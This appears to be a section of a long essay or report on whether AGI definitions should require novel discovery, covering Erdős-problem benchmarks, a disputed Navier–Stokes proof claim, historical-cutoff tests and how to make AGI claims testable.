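A model that has learned how to find slopes can answer slope questions nobody has asked before, but it took the method from its training documents. Some people therefore want an AGI to produce new ideas, such as a theorem or scientific theory nobody had thought of, as well as correct answers to new questions. In April 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman claimed that top scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from its o3 and o4-mini models. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary that discusses this claim, argues that if a model made a truly original prediction and a laboratory later confirmed it, it would be hard to deny that the model had some form of intelligence. It also predicts that experts will disagree for years about whether any language model has done so.

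### Insight in psychology and in the AI debate

Psychologists use "insight" for a sudden change in how a person sees a problem. In a classic experiment, Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks and asked them to attach the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. To find it, a person has to start seeing the box as a shelf instead of a container.

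In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate at regular intervals how close they felt to solving a problem. With algebra problems, the ratings rose gradually. With insight puzzles, they stayed low until just before the person found the answer. People sometimes suddenly feel they have solved a problem when their answer is wrong, so the feeling doesn't prove success.

People who argue about AI usually use "insight" to mean a new, correct and important idea that the system reached and recognized itself. They rarely care whether the idea came suddenly, which is what psychologists mean by the word. Someone who solves the candle problem has had an insight in the psychologists' sense without telling the world anything new, and a scientist can reach an important theory in small steps over several years. A model's written reasoning sometimes changes direction abruptly, which looks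 like sudden insight, but the text may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Outsiders can examine the model's ideas more easily than the process that produced them.

RAND's commentary distinguishes computational discoveries from conceptual ones. Its main computational example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its creators a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold made great progress on a very hard problem that scientists already understood well. A conceptual discovery is an idea that makes people say "I get it now" and that they can then build on. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, realized after a daydream about a snake eating its own tail that benzene molecules are rings. Conceptual discovery is close to what Boden called transformational creativity. According to the commentary, no language model was known to have achieved it as of June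 2025.

### A forum debate in February 2025

In February 2025, Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that language models had "never done anything important". He wrote that they had memorized more information than any human could, yet had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in science. He thought they could solve unseen problems with standard methods but could not do novel research.

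Demski, another researcher, replied with a story he had heard second-hand. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model suggested a cause and a change to the setup, and the change worked. The advice seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it came from somewhere online, but he kept searching and could not find it. Demski concluded only that the number of insights was probably more than zero, and asked whether anyone could confirm the story or offer a better example.

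Demski also had a reason to think such insights were possible. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris by combining information from many training examples, none of which named it. But people already knew where Paris was, so the experiment did not show that a model could produce knowledge that nobody had.

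Participants in the discussion suggested other cases, and most had an obvious weakness. Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, gave five ideas to a team studying drug-resistant bacteria, and one matched a result the team had not yet published. Another participant then found that the team had apparently published a related finding and given it to the system. Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, a result of some interest to mathematicians. But it did so by having a language model write millions of programs and testing them automatically.

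A paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez raised the question of how to divide credit between mathematicians and language models. Models had suggested an interesting conjecture and found a clearer proof of it than the human one, but the mathematicians had picked that proof out of many bad ones. One participant argued that human mathematicians also think of several half-formed ideas and reject most of them, so the credit should be shared when a model produces the ideas and a person selects among them. He warned that if people give the human all the credit until a model can do everything alone, that model's arrival will look like a sudden leap. Wyeth doubted that the proof was the model's insight, because people had proved the result first.

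In another reply in the debate, a participant assumed that language models had already produced some insights, since even a program that prints random words will eventually print one. The participant thought the important question was whether a model could generate and recognize insights by itself at least as often as human scientists do. In early 2025 the participant thought the answer was no, because otherwise scientists would already be working very differently.

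Wyeth also explained what would change his mind. Proving any open mathematical conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made it up for that purpose, but finding faults in unpublished code would not. Because he stated this in advance, his claim was much easier to test than a general demand for insight.

### Six conditions

The demand for insight combines several conditions, and a case can meet some of them without the others.

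| Condition | What would support it | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is new | A thorough search finds no earlier version | The model retrieves a forgotten paper |
| It is correct | A checked proof or a successful experiment | A convincing argument with a gap |
| It is important | Specialists wanted it beforehand or use it afterwards | An answer to a question nobody had worked on |
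| The system reached it | A full record of the prompts and other help | A researcher supplies most of the answer |
| The system recognized it | The system selects it from its own output | A researcher sorts through hundreds of failures |
| The system does this reliably | The number of successes and of attempts | A company announces only its successes |

"New" here means new to everyone, not just to the system. Importance is probably the hardest condition to judge. RAND's commentary points out that it isn't very difficult to produce a correct new result, for example by joining several known facts in a short chain of logic, and that researchers decide what is interesting partly by taste and fashion.

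Recognizing good ideas matters because they are rare. Suppose a system produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. It approves 9 of the good ones, but also 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of the roughly 59 ideas it approves are good, so a scientist who tested them all would waste about five experiments out of six. A system that never approved a bad idea would be far more useful, even if it produced the same number of good ones.

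In mathematics, software can do part of this work. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. If a model writes a thousand flawed proofs and one sound one, Lean rejects the flawed ones, but it does not check whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Solutions that were already in the library

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder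 explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

The solutions were useful to Bloom, but they were not new. The mistake also shows that a problem's place on a list of open problems is, by itself, weak evidence that it is unsolved. If GPT-5 had written out the old proofs without naming their sources, the claim would have been much harder to refute.

Later cases were less clear. In January 2026, OpenAI and Harmonic, another AI company, said that their systems had solved an Erdős problem. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work and questioned whether the approach was new. Even a proof that doesn't appear in the literature can consist almost entirely of known techniques.

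### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to test discovery under controlled conditions in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The paper cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, often leave out the cost, and do not make clear how much mathematicians helped. Tao also noted that it is often unclear how much of a solution already existed. At one extreme, the model reproduces a published proof, but it may also combine known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

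Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026, from 652 on his site. He included only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 to spend, 72 hours, and no human guidance or internet access. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. One solution took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes discoveries at this level as "real but still fairly uncommon". In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000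 for each of the five problems solved.

One of the additional solutions answered a question that Erdős first considered in 1931, about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* numbers. He conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which the fraction was about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

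These results meet the standard Wyeth set in 2025. Erdős did not pose his problems for a language model to solve, no solution was known when the test began, and Lean checked the proofs. The results also meet most of the six conditions. Astra worked alone, and the failures are on record. The results are weaker on recognition, because Astra could use Lean to check whether a proof was correct, but Bloom had decided which questions were worth answering.

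Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemmas, the smaller statements on which a proof depends, is often much harder than proving them. This limits what the test shows, but Litt's point also counts in Astra's favor, because nobody gave Astra the intermediate steps of its proofs and it probably had to find some useful smaller questions itself.

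It is also hard to say how new the ideas in the proofs are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about sums by constructing a sequence of matrices, or tables of numbers. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural. Judging which idea made the proof work, and whether it was new, depends on this kind of human study.

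The two successes out of 68 cannot be compared directly with a human success rate, because Bloom included only problems that people had failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month. Bloom had fixed the list beforehand, so OpenAI could not have chosen it to suit its successes, but outsiders still do not know how many attempts OpenAI made or what they cost.

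### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

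On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found such a case, in which a fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of the model worked together and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

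OpenAI's staff chose the problem. They launched the project after they heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Problems. They assigned different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used another AI tool to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The mathematical arguments may all have come from the model, but people decided what to work on and when to change direction.

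Mathematicians then disagreed about how new the proof was. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI had relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed, but their solution required an outside force that was not smooth. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". By October, several groups of experts who had read the proof thought it did not follow the Spanish method, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*. One of these experts, Gonzalo Cao-Labora, suggested that OpenAI had published without understanding what its model had done. He also thought the similarities might be superficial, which would make the proof more original than it first seemed.

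There was also a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same equations using several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work, which OpenAI denied having seen. The company first said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. ITHome reports that, after an investigation, OpenAI ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts of the previous two months.

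A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Another objection is that OpenAI answered a less interesting question. The official problem statement allows an outside force, but many mathematicians care more about what a fluid does without one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) calls this a controversial loophole. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

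On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper in which they claim to settle the version without a force. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had chosen the approach, and Claude had supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those steps and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out, someone still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem, and nobody outside the two teams had reported such a check for either proof.

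These claims test RAND's distinction because the results, if they hold up, are among the most important in mathematics, yet so far they have not made many people say "I get it now". The proofs may still contain new concepts, since a concept can go unnoticed in a long proof until somebody explains it, and mathematicians have only begun that work. ITHome reports that OpenAI published about 400 more mathematical results in early October, and that mathematicians expect to need years to digest them. If a definition counts an idea as an insight only after people understand it, then whether a system meets that definition will depend on how quickly people read its proofs.

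### Whose idea it was

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results from August 2026, argues that when a model generates an entire proof, claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the result came about. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed how much guidance people gave the model or how many other problems it had failed to solve. Without that information, outsiders can check whether the proofs are correct but not how much of the work the model did.

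An AI system's result can depend on human expertise even when the prompt is simple. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by an organization that tests AI systems, quotes Anthropic's account of a non-mathematician on its staff who asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR points out that people may have used expert knowledge when they chose the problem, trained the model and checked the result.

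The same problem would arise in a laboratory science. Suppose a research group studied an enzyme for years and shared its findings with a model, which then proposed what the enzyme does. Even a correct proposal would be weak evidence of insight if the group had supplied the main idea, but stronger evidence if the model had noticed something in the findings that the group had missed. A record of what each contributed would help show which had happened, while another experiment on the enzyme would not.

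### How often discoveries happen

Individual successes do not show whether AI has made discoveries more common. METR looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery by people and machines. It counted any advance in public knowledge, so its figures include many results that nobody would call insights.

The clearest change was in computer security. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. But many of the newly disclosed flaws were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws that METR could link to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

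METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the change was hard to measure. Researchers posted 377 combinatorics papers to the main online archive in January 2026 and 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. METR also checked several well-known lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before language models could solve them. AI had helped solve three of these problems in 2026. METR considers this weak evidence, and it published its note before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

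METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve the efficiency of algorithms such as chess programs and methods for training small language models. This surprised METR because AI companies had reported many such improvements. The companies may be keeping their best results secret. People may also have spent more money on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to make algorithms more efficient, or current models may be better at finding flaws.

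These figures do not measure how reliable any particular model is, because METR did not know how many attempts failed. But the rate seems to depend heavily on the field, which suggests that a general claim about whether AI "can make discoveries" is too crude. A definition of AGI that requires discovery should therefore state which fields count, and whether doing very well in one can make up for doing badly in the others.

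### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would make it easier to show that an idea is new to a system. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists already know that the theory is correct and important, and the model cannot have memorized it if the training data really stop in 1911.

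By 1911, many of the ideas behind general relativity were available. Einstein had argued in 1907 that a person in a falling elevator would not feel gravity. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). But nobody had explained gravity as the curvature of space and time or found equations for it.

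The test therefore allows recombination, but the system must find an extremely valuable combination and work out the missing equations. Testers could also check the result by its numerical predictions. In 1911, Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by a little over 0.8 arcseconds. General relativity gives about twice that. Deriving both the larger figure and Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century would show that a model had done much more than write vaguely about curved space.

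A few researchers have begun to train models only on old texts, though mainly to study history. A group at the University of Zurich created Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with several cutoff dates, the earliest in 1913. That is slightly later than the cutoff in Hassabis's test, and the difference matters because in 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an early version of general relativity that already described gravity with the mathematics of curved spaces.

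The small amount of old text is a serious problem. Training a modern model on eight trillion tokens uses a hundred times as much text as Ranke-4B's training did. If a model trained on old books failed to discover general relativity, it might be because the model had learned too little to do any physics well. Developers could also train it on synthetic problems, but a modern model or physicist would have to write them and could easily introduce later ideas.

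Later knowledge can also leak into the test in other ways. A library catalog may list a scanned reprint under the date of the first edition, even though the reprint has a new introduction. The testers may also supply the central idea themselves, for example by asking whether gravity could be a kind of curvature. If they run the model 1,000 times and pick the answer most like Einstein's, the testers have recognized the right theory for it. To avoid this, the model would have to choose its best theory before anyone compared it with the right one.

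Even a well-run test would cover only one discovery, and a model can succeed once through a habit that happens to work. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune. In 1859, he tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed close to the Sun does not exist. A model that always proposed a new planet would pass a test based on Uranus and fail one based on Mercury. Testers would need many discoveries with different cutoff dates, as well as questions from the same periods where the obvious idea turned out to be wrong.

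No historical test is fully novel by Chollet's developer-aware standard, because the model's developers know what it is supposed to find. Open problems do not have this weakness, and by late 2026 they had also become a practical way to test models at full strength, at least in mathematics. Hassabis's test remains useful because it could show whether a system can change the basic concepts of a science without being told which ones are wrong.

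### Most people would fail

The main objection to requiring discovery is that almost nobody would pass. Most adults never prove an open conjecture or propose a successful scientific theory. Of all the physicists working in 1911, only Einstein completed general relativity by his own route, although David Hilbert came close to the equations in 1915 after Einstein had explained the problem to him. If AGI means roughly human-level ability, it cannot require discoveries that almost no human makes.

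Wyeth's remark about memory suggests a reply. A language model has trained on a large part of what people have written, of which any one person knows only a small part. We would expect a person who had read and remembered every paper in chemistry and biology to notice some useful connection that specialists in each field had missed. METR recalls that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point in April 2025, when he wondered why models that had memorized so much had not made a single discovery. On this argument, failing to discover anything counts more against a language model than against an ordinary person.

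The reply was reasonable in early 2025, but it does not make discovery a necessary condition. It shows at most that a model with no discoveries lacks some ability we would expect in a person with the same knowledge. It is also much weaker now that models have solved open problems, though a critic can still ask why the discoveries are concentrated in mathematics and computer security, where answers are relatively easy to check.

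Another way to keep the requirement is to use Boden's personal standard, which asks only for ideas that are new to whoever has them. Ordinary people can meet this standard, for example by finding a way to repair a bicycle with a piece of string, but testers would again have to show that the system had not encountered the idea in training.

Discovery is more convincing as a sufficient condition, but only for part of what AGI means. A system that solves an open problem without help has clearly done more than repeat a stored answer, but it has not shown broad ability. FunSearch found a new set of points but could do little else, and AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation. Astra's Erdős proofs are strong evidence that it can reason about unfamiliar mathematics, but they give much less evidence about how it would deal with an unfamiliar kitchen or a quarrel between colleagues, which many people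 who will never prove a theorem handle well.

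## Making the definition precise enough to apply

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was instead a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

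Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang did not mention the definition he had accepted in March, a system able to create a billion-dollar company. Huang did mention that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, but that indicates how much computing power was used in training, not what the model can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester quotes this reply in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, where it agrees with Huang's conclusion but not with how he reached it.

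It is fair to call both claims vague, but people use the word for several faults that don't all have the same remedy.

### Four faults that people call vagueness

Some terms are vague because they have no sharp cutoff. If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, removing one still leaves a heap, but repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites problem. AI models also improve in steps, and it may be impossible to pick out the one that became AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman expected AI to "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. A tester can solve this problem by setting a pass mark, just as legislators set a voting age of 18 although nobody's judgment changes overnight. The line will be somewhat arbitrary,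 so it matters little which side a borderline system falls on.

A claim can also leave out a parameter, as "Ann is tall" does if nobody knows whether Ann is a child or a basketball player. OpenAI has described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in response in the magazine Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked what tools and memory the systems could use.

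ARC Prize's definition has a similar gap, because it requires a system to acquire any human skill "as efficiently as a human can" without specifying which resource to measure. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 but cost hundreds of dollars per game, while ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity. Astra's price covers more than electricity, but the difference is still enormous. Naming the resource would remove this ambiguity, though people might dispute the choice.

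Another difficulty is that ability has several dimensions, with no agreed way to weight them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. They weighted ten abilities equally, which gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. If on-the-spot reasoning instead counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 15% and GPT-5 about 63%.

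Anyone can choose weights for the abilities, but others may have equally good reasons to choose different ones. Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. For example, GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weights could rank it lower. A definition that requires full marks on every ability also avoids the problem, because the weights then affect only the measure of progress towards that standard.

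Stipulating a definition does not help when people disagree about what they want to measure. Huang's March definition was about business success, OpenAI's charter is about work, and ARC Prize's definition is about learning. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world, which they consider historically central to the idea. If Huang stipulated that "AGI" means a system that can create a billion-dollar company, his claim would be clear, but it would not answer Marcus, who cares about flexibility. Similarly, a definition that requires reasoning about novel situations would not satisfy someone who cares only whether AI can do people's jobs.

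### Replacing a loose concept with a sharper one

Rudolf Carnap, whose requirements for a good definition Wang adopted, used "explication" to mean replacing a loose concept with a sharper one that serves some purpose better. One of his examples was "fish", which in everyday speech once covered whales because they live in the sea and swim. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because they could state many more general truths about the animals it covers, not because they had found the everyday usage to be wrong.

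Carnap also discussed how scientists replaced "warm" with temperature. Two people may disagree about whether a room is warm and still agree that it is 19 °C. A scale is another way to deal with matters of degree, since it makes drawing a line less important. A score for general ability would do the same for AGI if people agreed on how to measure that ability.

Because an explication serves a purpose, one loose concept can have several good replacements. A contract needs a condition that a court can verify. A government preparing for unemployment needs to know which jobs AI can do, however it learned to do them. Researchers who want systems that can cope with unforeseen situations have a better reason to include reasoning about novel situations in the definition.

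The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept can change the subject and leave the original question unanswered. This is a danger with AGI. A company could define AGI as a high score on a set of puzzles, achieve that score, and tell investors that AGI will transform the economy. The definition would be precise, but the prediction would still depend on the original, looser concept.

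### Whether a test measures what it names

In psychology, a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the quality it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. A test can lack validity because it omits part of the quality or because something else affects the scores.

ARC-AGI-3 omits much of what people mean by general intelligence. ARC Prize designed its games to test how well a system explores, models its surroundings, sets goals, and plans. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the games measure "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" but not all of human intelligence. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues count working out what other people believe and want as part of on-the-spot reasoning, and games without other players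 hardly test that.

Scores can also reflect something other than the intended ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues. Test takers can also have the intended ability but fail because the procedure is unfamiliar or they have trouble perceiving the material. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, *A Definition of AGI* suggests that low scores on visual reasoning might come from difficulty perceiving the images rather than from poor logic. Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness may partly reflect how well it takes notes.

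Giving machines tests made for people raises a further problem. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so even a short test provides some information about abilities it doesn't measure. This pattern may not hold for AI models. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics but had no ability to store new long-term memories, a combination that in a person would probably indicate a neurological disorder. A model's success on unfamiliar puzzles is therefore weaker evidence about its other abilities than the same success would be for a person.

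### Sharp tests and shifting verdicts

The drawback of a precise test is that developers can train for it, as Nvidia's team did with machine-made grid puzzles. A loose definition is harder to train for, but it lets people change the verdict after each success, which researchers call the AI effect. A well-known version, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

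Turing proposed the Turing test because he found the question of whether machines can think too unclear to discuss. Chatbots later became very good at conversation, but few people concluded that machines could think. Many decided instead that conversation was a worse test than it had seemed.

That change of mind may have been justified, because a success can reveal a way to pass the test that nobody had considered when it was designed. But a critic who never says in advance what would be enough can give the same reply after every success, and so can never be shown to be wrong.

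Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the standard for AGI toward superintelligence. It notes that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* but then answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus and Brundage had published the tasks around the end of 2024, before *A Definition of AGI* appeared, so Marcus did not invent a new standard for Astra. But Forrester has a point that the standard is high, since one of the tasks is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do.

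One way to reduce the conflict is to fix the rules of a test in advance but change the questions each time. Hendrycks and colleagues specify abilities and kinds of tasks, and let testers use the best evaluations available at the time. A developer could still train a model to remember stories, for instance, but if the model could then remember any new story, it would have the ability the test is meant to measure. However, two testers may choose different questions and get different scores for the same model.

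### A template

Settling seven points before the test removes most of the unstated parameters from a novelty-based claim. The table applies the seven points to Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3.

| Point to settle | What to state | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Body of experience | Whose experience counts, and up to what date | Astra's training data and what its developers knew at release, including the format and 25 public games |
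| Measure of novelty | How to measure distance from that experience, and how much is enough | Hidden games with rules unlike those of existing video games; no outside comparison with the training data |
| Tasks | What the system must do, and who chooses | 55 semi-private games made by ARC Prize |
| Allowed tools | Memory, software, internet access and human help | OpenAI's memory features, but no code interpreter |
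| Human comparison group | Who took the test, and under what conditions | About 500 members of the public; the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed a level |
| Threshold | The result that counts as success | Fewer actions than the baseline on more than half of the levels |
| Evidence of process | What would show reasoning rather than recall | Astra's notes on rules and plans; its retained reasoning is hidden |

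ARC Prize set no pass mark for AGI, so this threshold is only an illustration. It is reasonable, though, because a typical successful player would beat the median on about half of the levels. Astra beat it on 96%, which meets the threshold. This supports the claim that Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, can learn unfamiliar turn-based games in fewer actions than a typical successful player. The result is impressive, but the claim is much narrower than "AGI has arrived".

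The table also shows two weaknesses in the evidence. The comparison with the training data is missing, and the best evidence of process comes from a different setup than the best evidence of performance. The notes are those that Astra selected to carry forward in the Standard harness, whereas the 96% figure comes from the Provider Adapter.

Changing a single point in the template can change whether a system meets the definition. If Astra can use only its own notes as tools, its score falls to 62.7%. If the tasks include every skill a human can acquire, as ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires, the games alone cannot settle whether Astra qualifies. Filling in the template makes a claim testable, but people still have to argue about which tasks represent general intelligence.

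### Different verdicts on Astra

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, compared Astra's published results with many proposed tests for AGI. These included Turing's test, the Lovelace Test, Wozniak's coffee test and an employment test proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. The society found that none of the tests is generally accepted. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, it concluded that the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra an AGI.

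The society distinguished direct tests of Astra from estimates, results for earlier models, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. A missing result counts as neither a failure nor evidence of success. The society noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model, so finding it does not count as Astra's achievement. A company could have several systems that together cover most human abilities without any one of them being general.

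The next table combines some of the society's comparisons with other published judgments. The result for multi-step workflows comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

| Definition or test | Requirement | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Converse like a person | Results from earlier GPT models | No direct result |
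| Huang's March definition | Create a billion-dollar company | No known example | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows | Not shown |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | The paper scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Unknown |
| ARC Prize's definition | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do | Near-perfect score on one set of games | ARC Prize does not claim AGI |
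| Forrester's first stage | Learn, collaborate and build tools in one domain under close supervision | Learning within a session, new software tools, unreliable collaboration | AGI, but "barely competent" |

Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, before Astra existed. But its general definition requires software to pursue goals autonomously across domains, while the first of its four stages requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester calls Astra an AGI for reaching a stage that falls short of that definition. It also cites Astra's score of 62.7% alongside the software libraries Astra wrote during the games, but Astra wrote those libraries in a separate trial with a code interpreter, which the harness used for that score did not provide.

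Forrester and ARC Prize disagree about the label much more than about what Astra can do. Both accept the same scores and recognize limits on what those scores show. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested identifying such verbal disputes by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "AGI", Forrester and ARC Prize would have fairly little to argue about. More of Walsh's doubt about Brockman's claim would remain, because Walsh expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and testing that prediction doesn't require a definition of AGI.

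### Giving novelty a smaller role

*A Definition of AGI* makes handling novelty a small part of a broad profile of abilities. It gives 10% of the total score to on-the-spot reasoning, which covers deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds and adaptation. One of these, adaptation, includes a task in which the test taker infers an unstated sorting rule from feedback on earlier attempts, which resembles working out the rules of a game in ARC-AGI-3.

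Another 10% is for storing new long-term memories, which also matters in unfamiliar situations. A system that works out how to use a strange machine on Monday and forgets by Tuesday must solve the same problem again. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, and ZDNet Korea reports that the researchers considered it the only area that needed a substantial research breakthrough. Forrester also noticed that Astra lost what it had learned in a game when the run ended.

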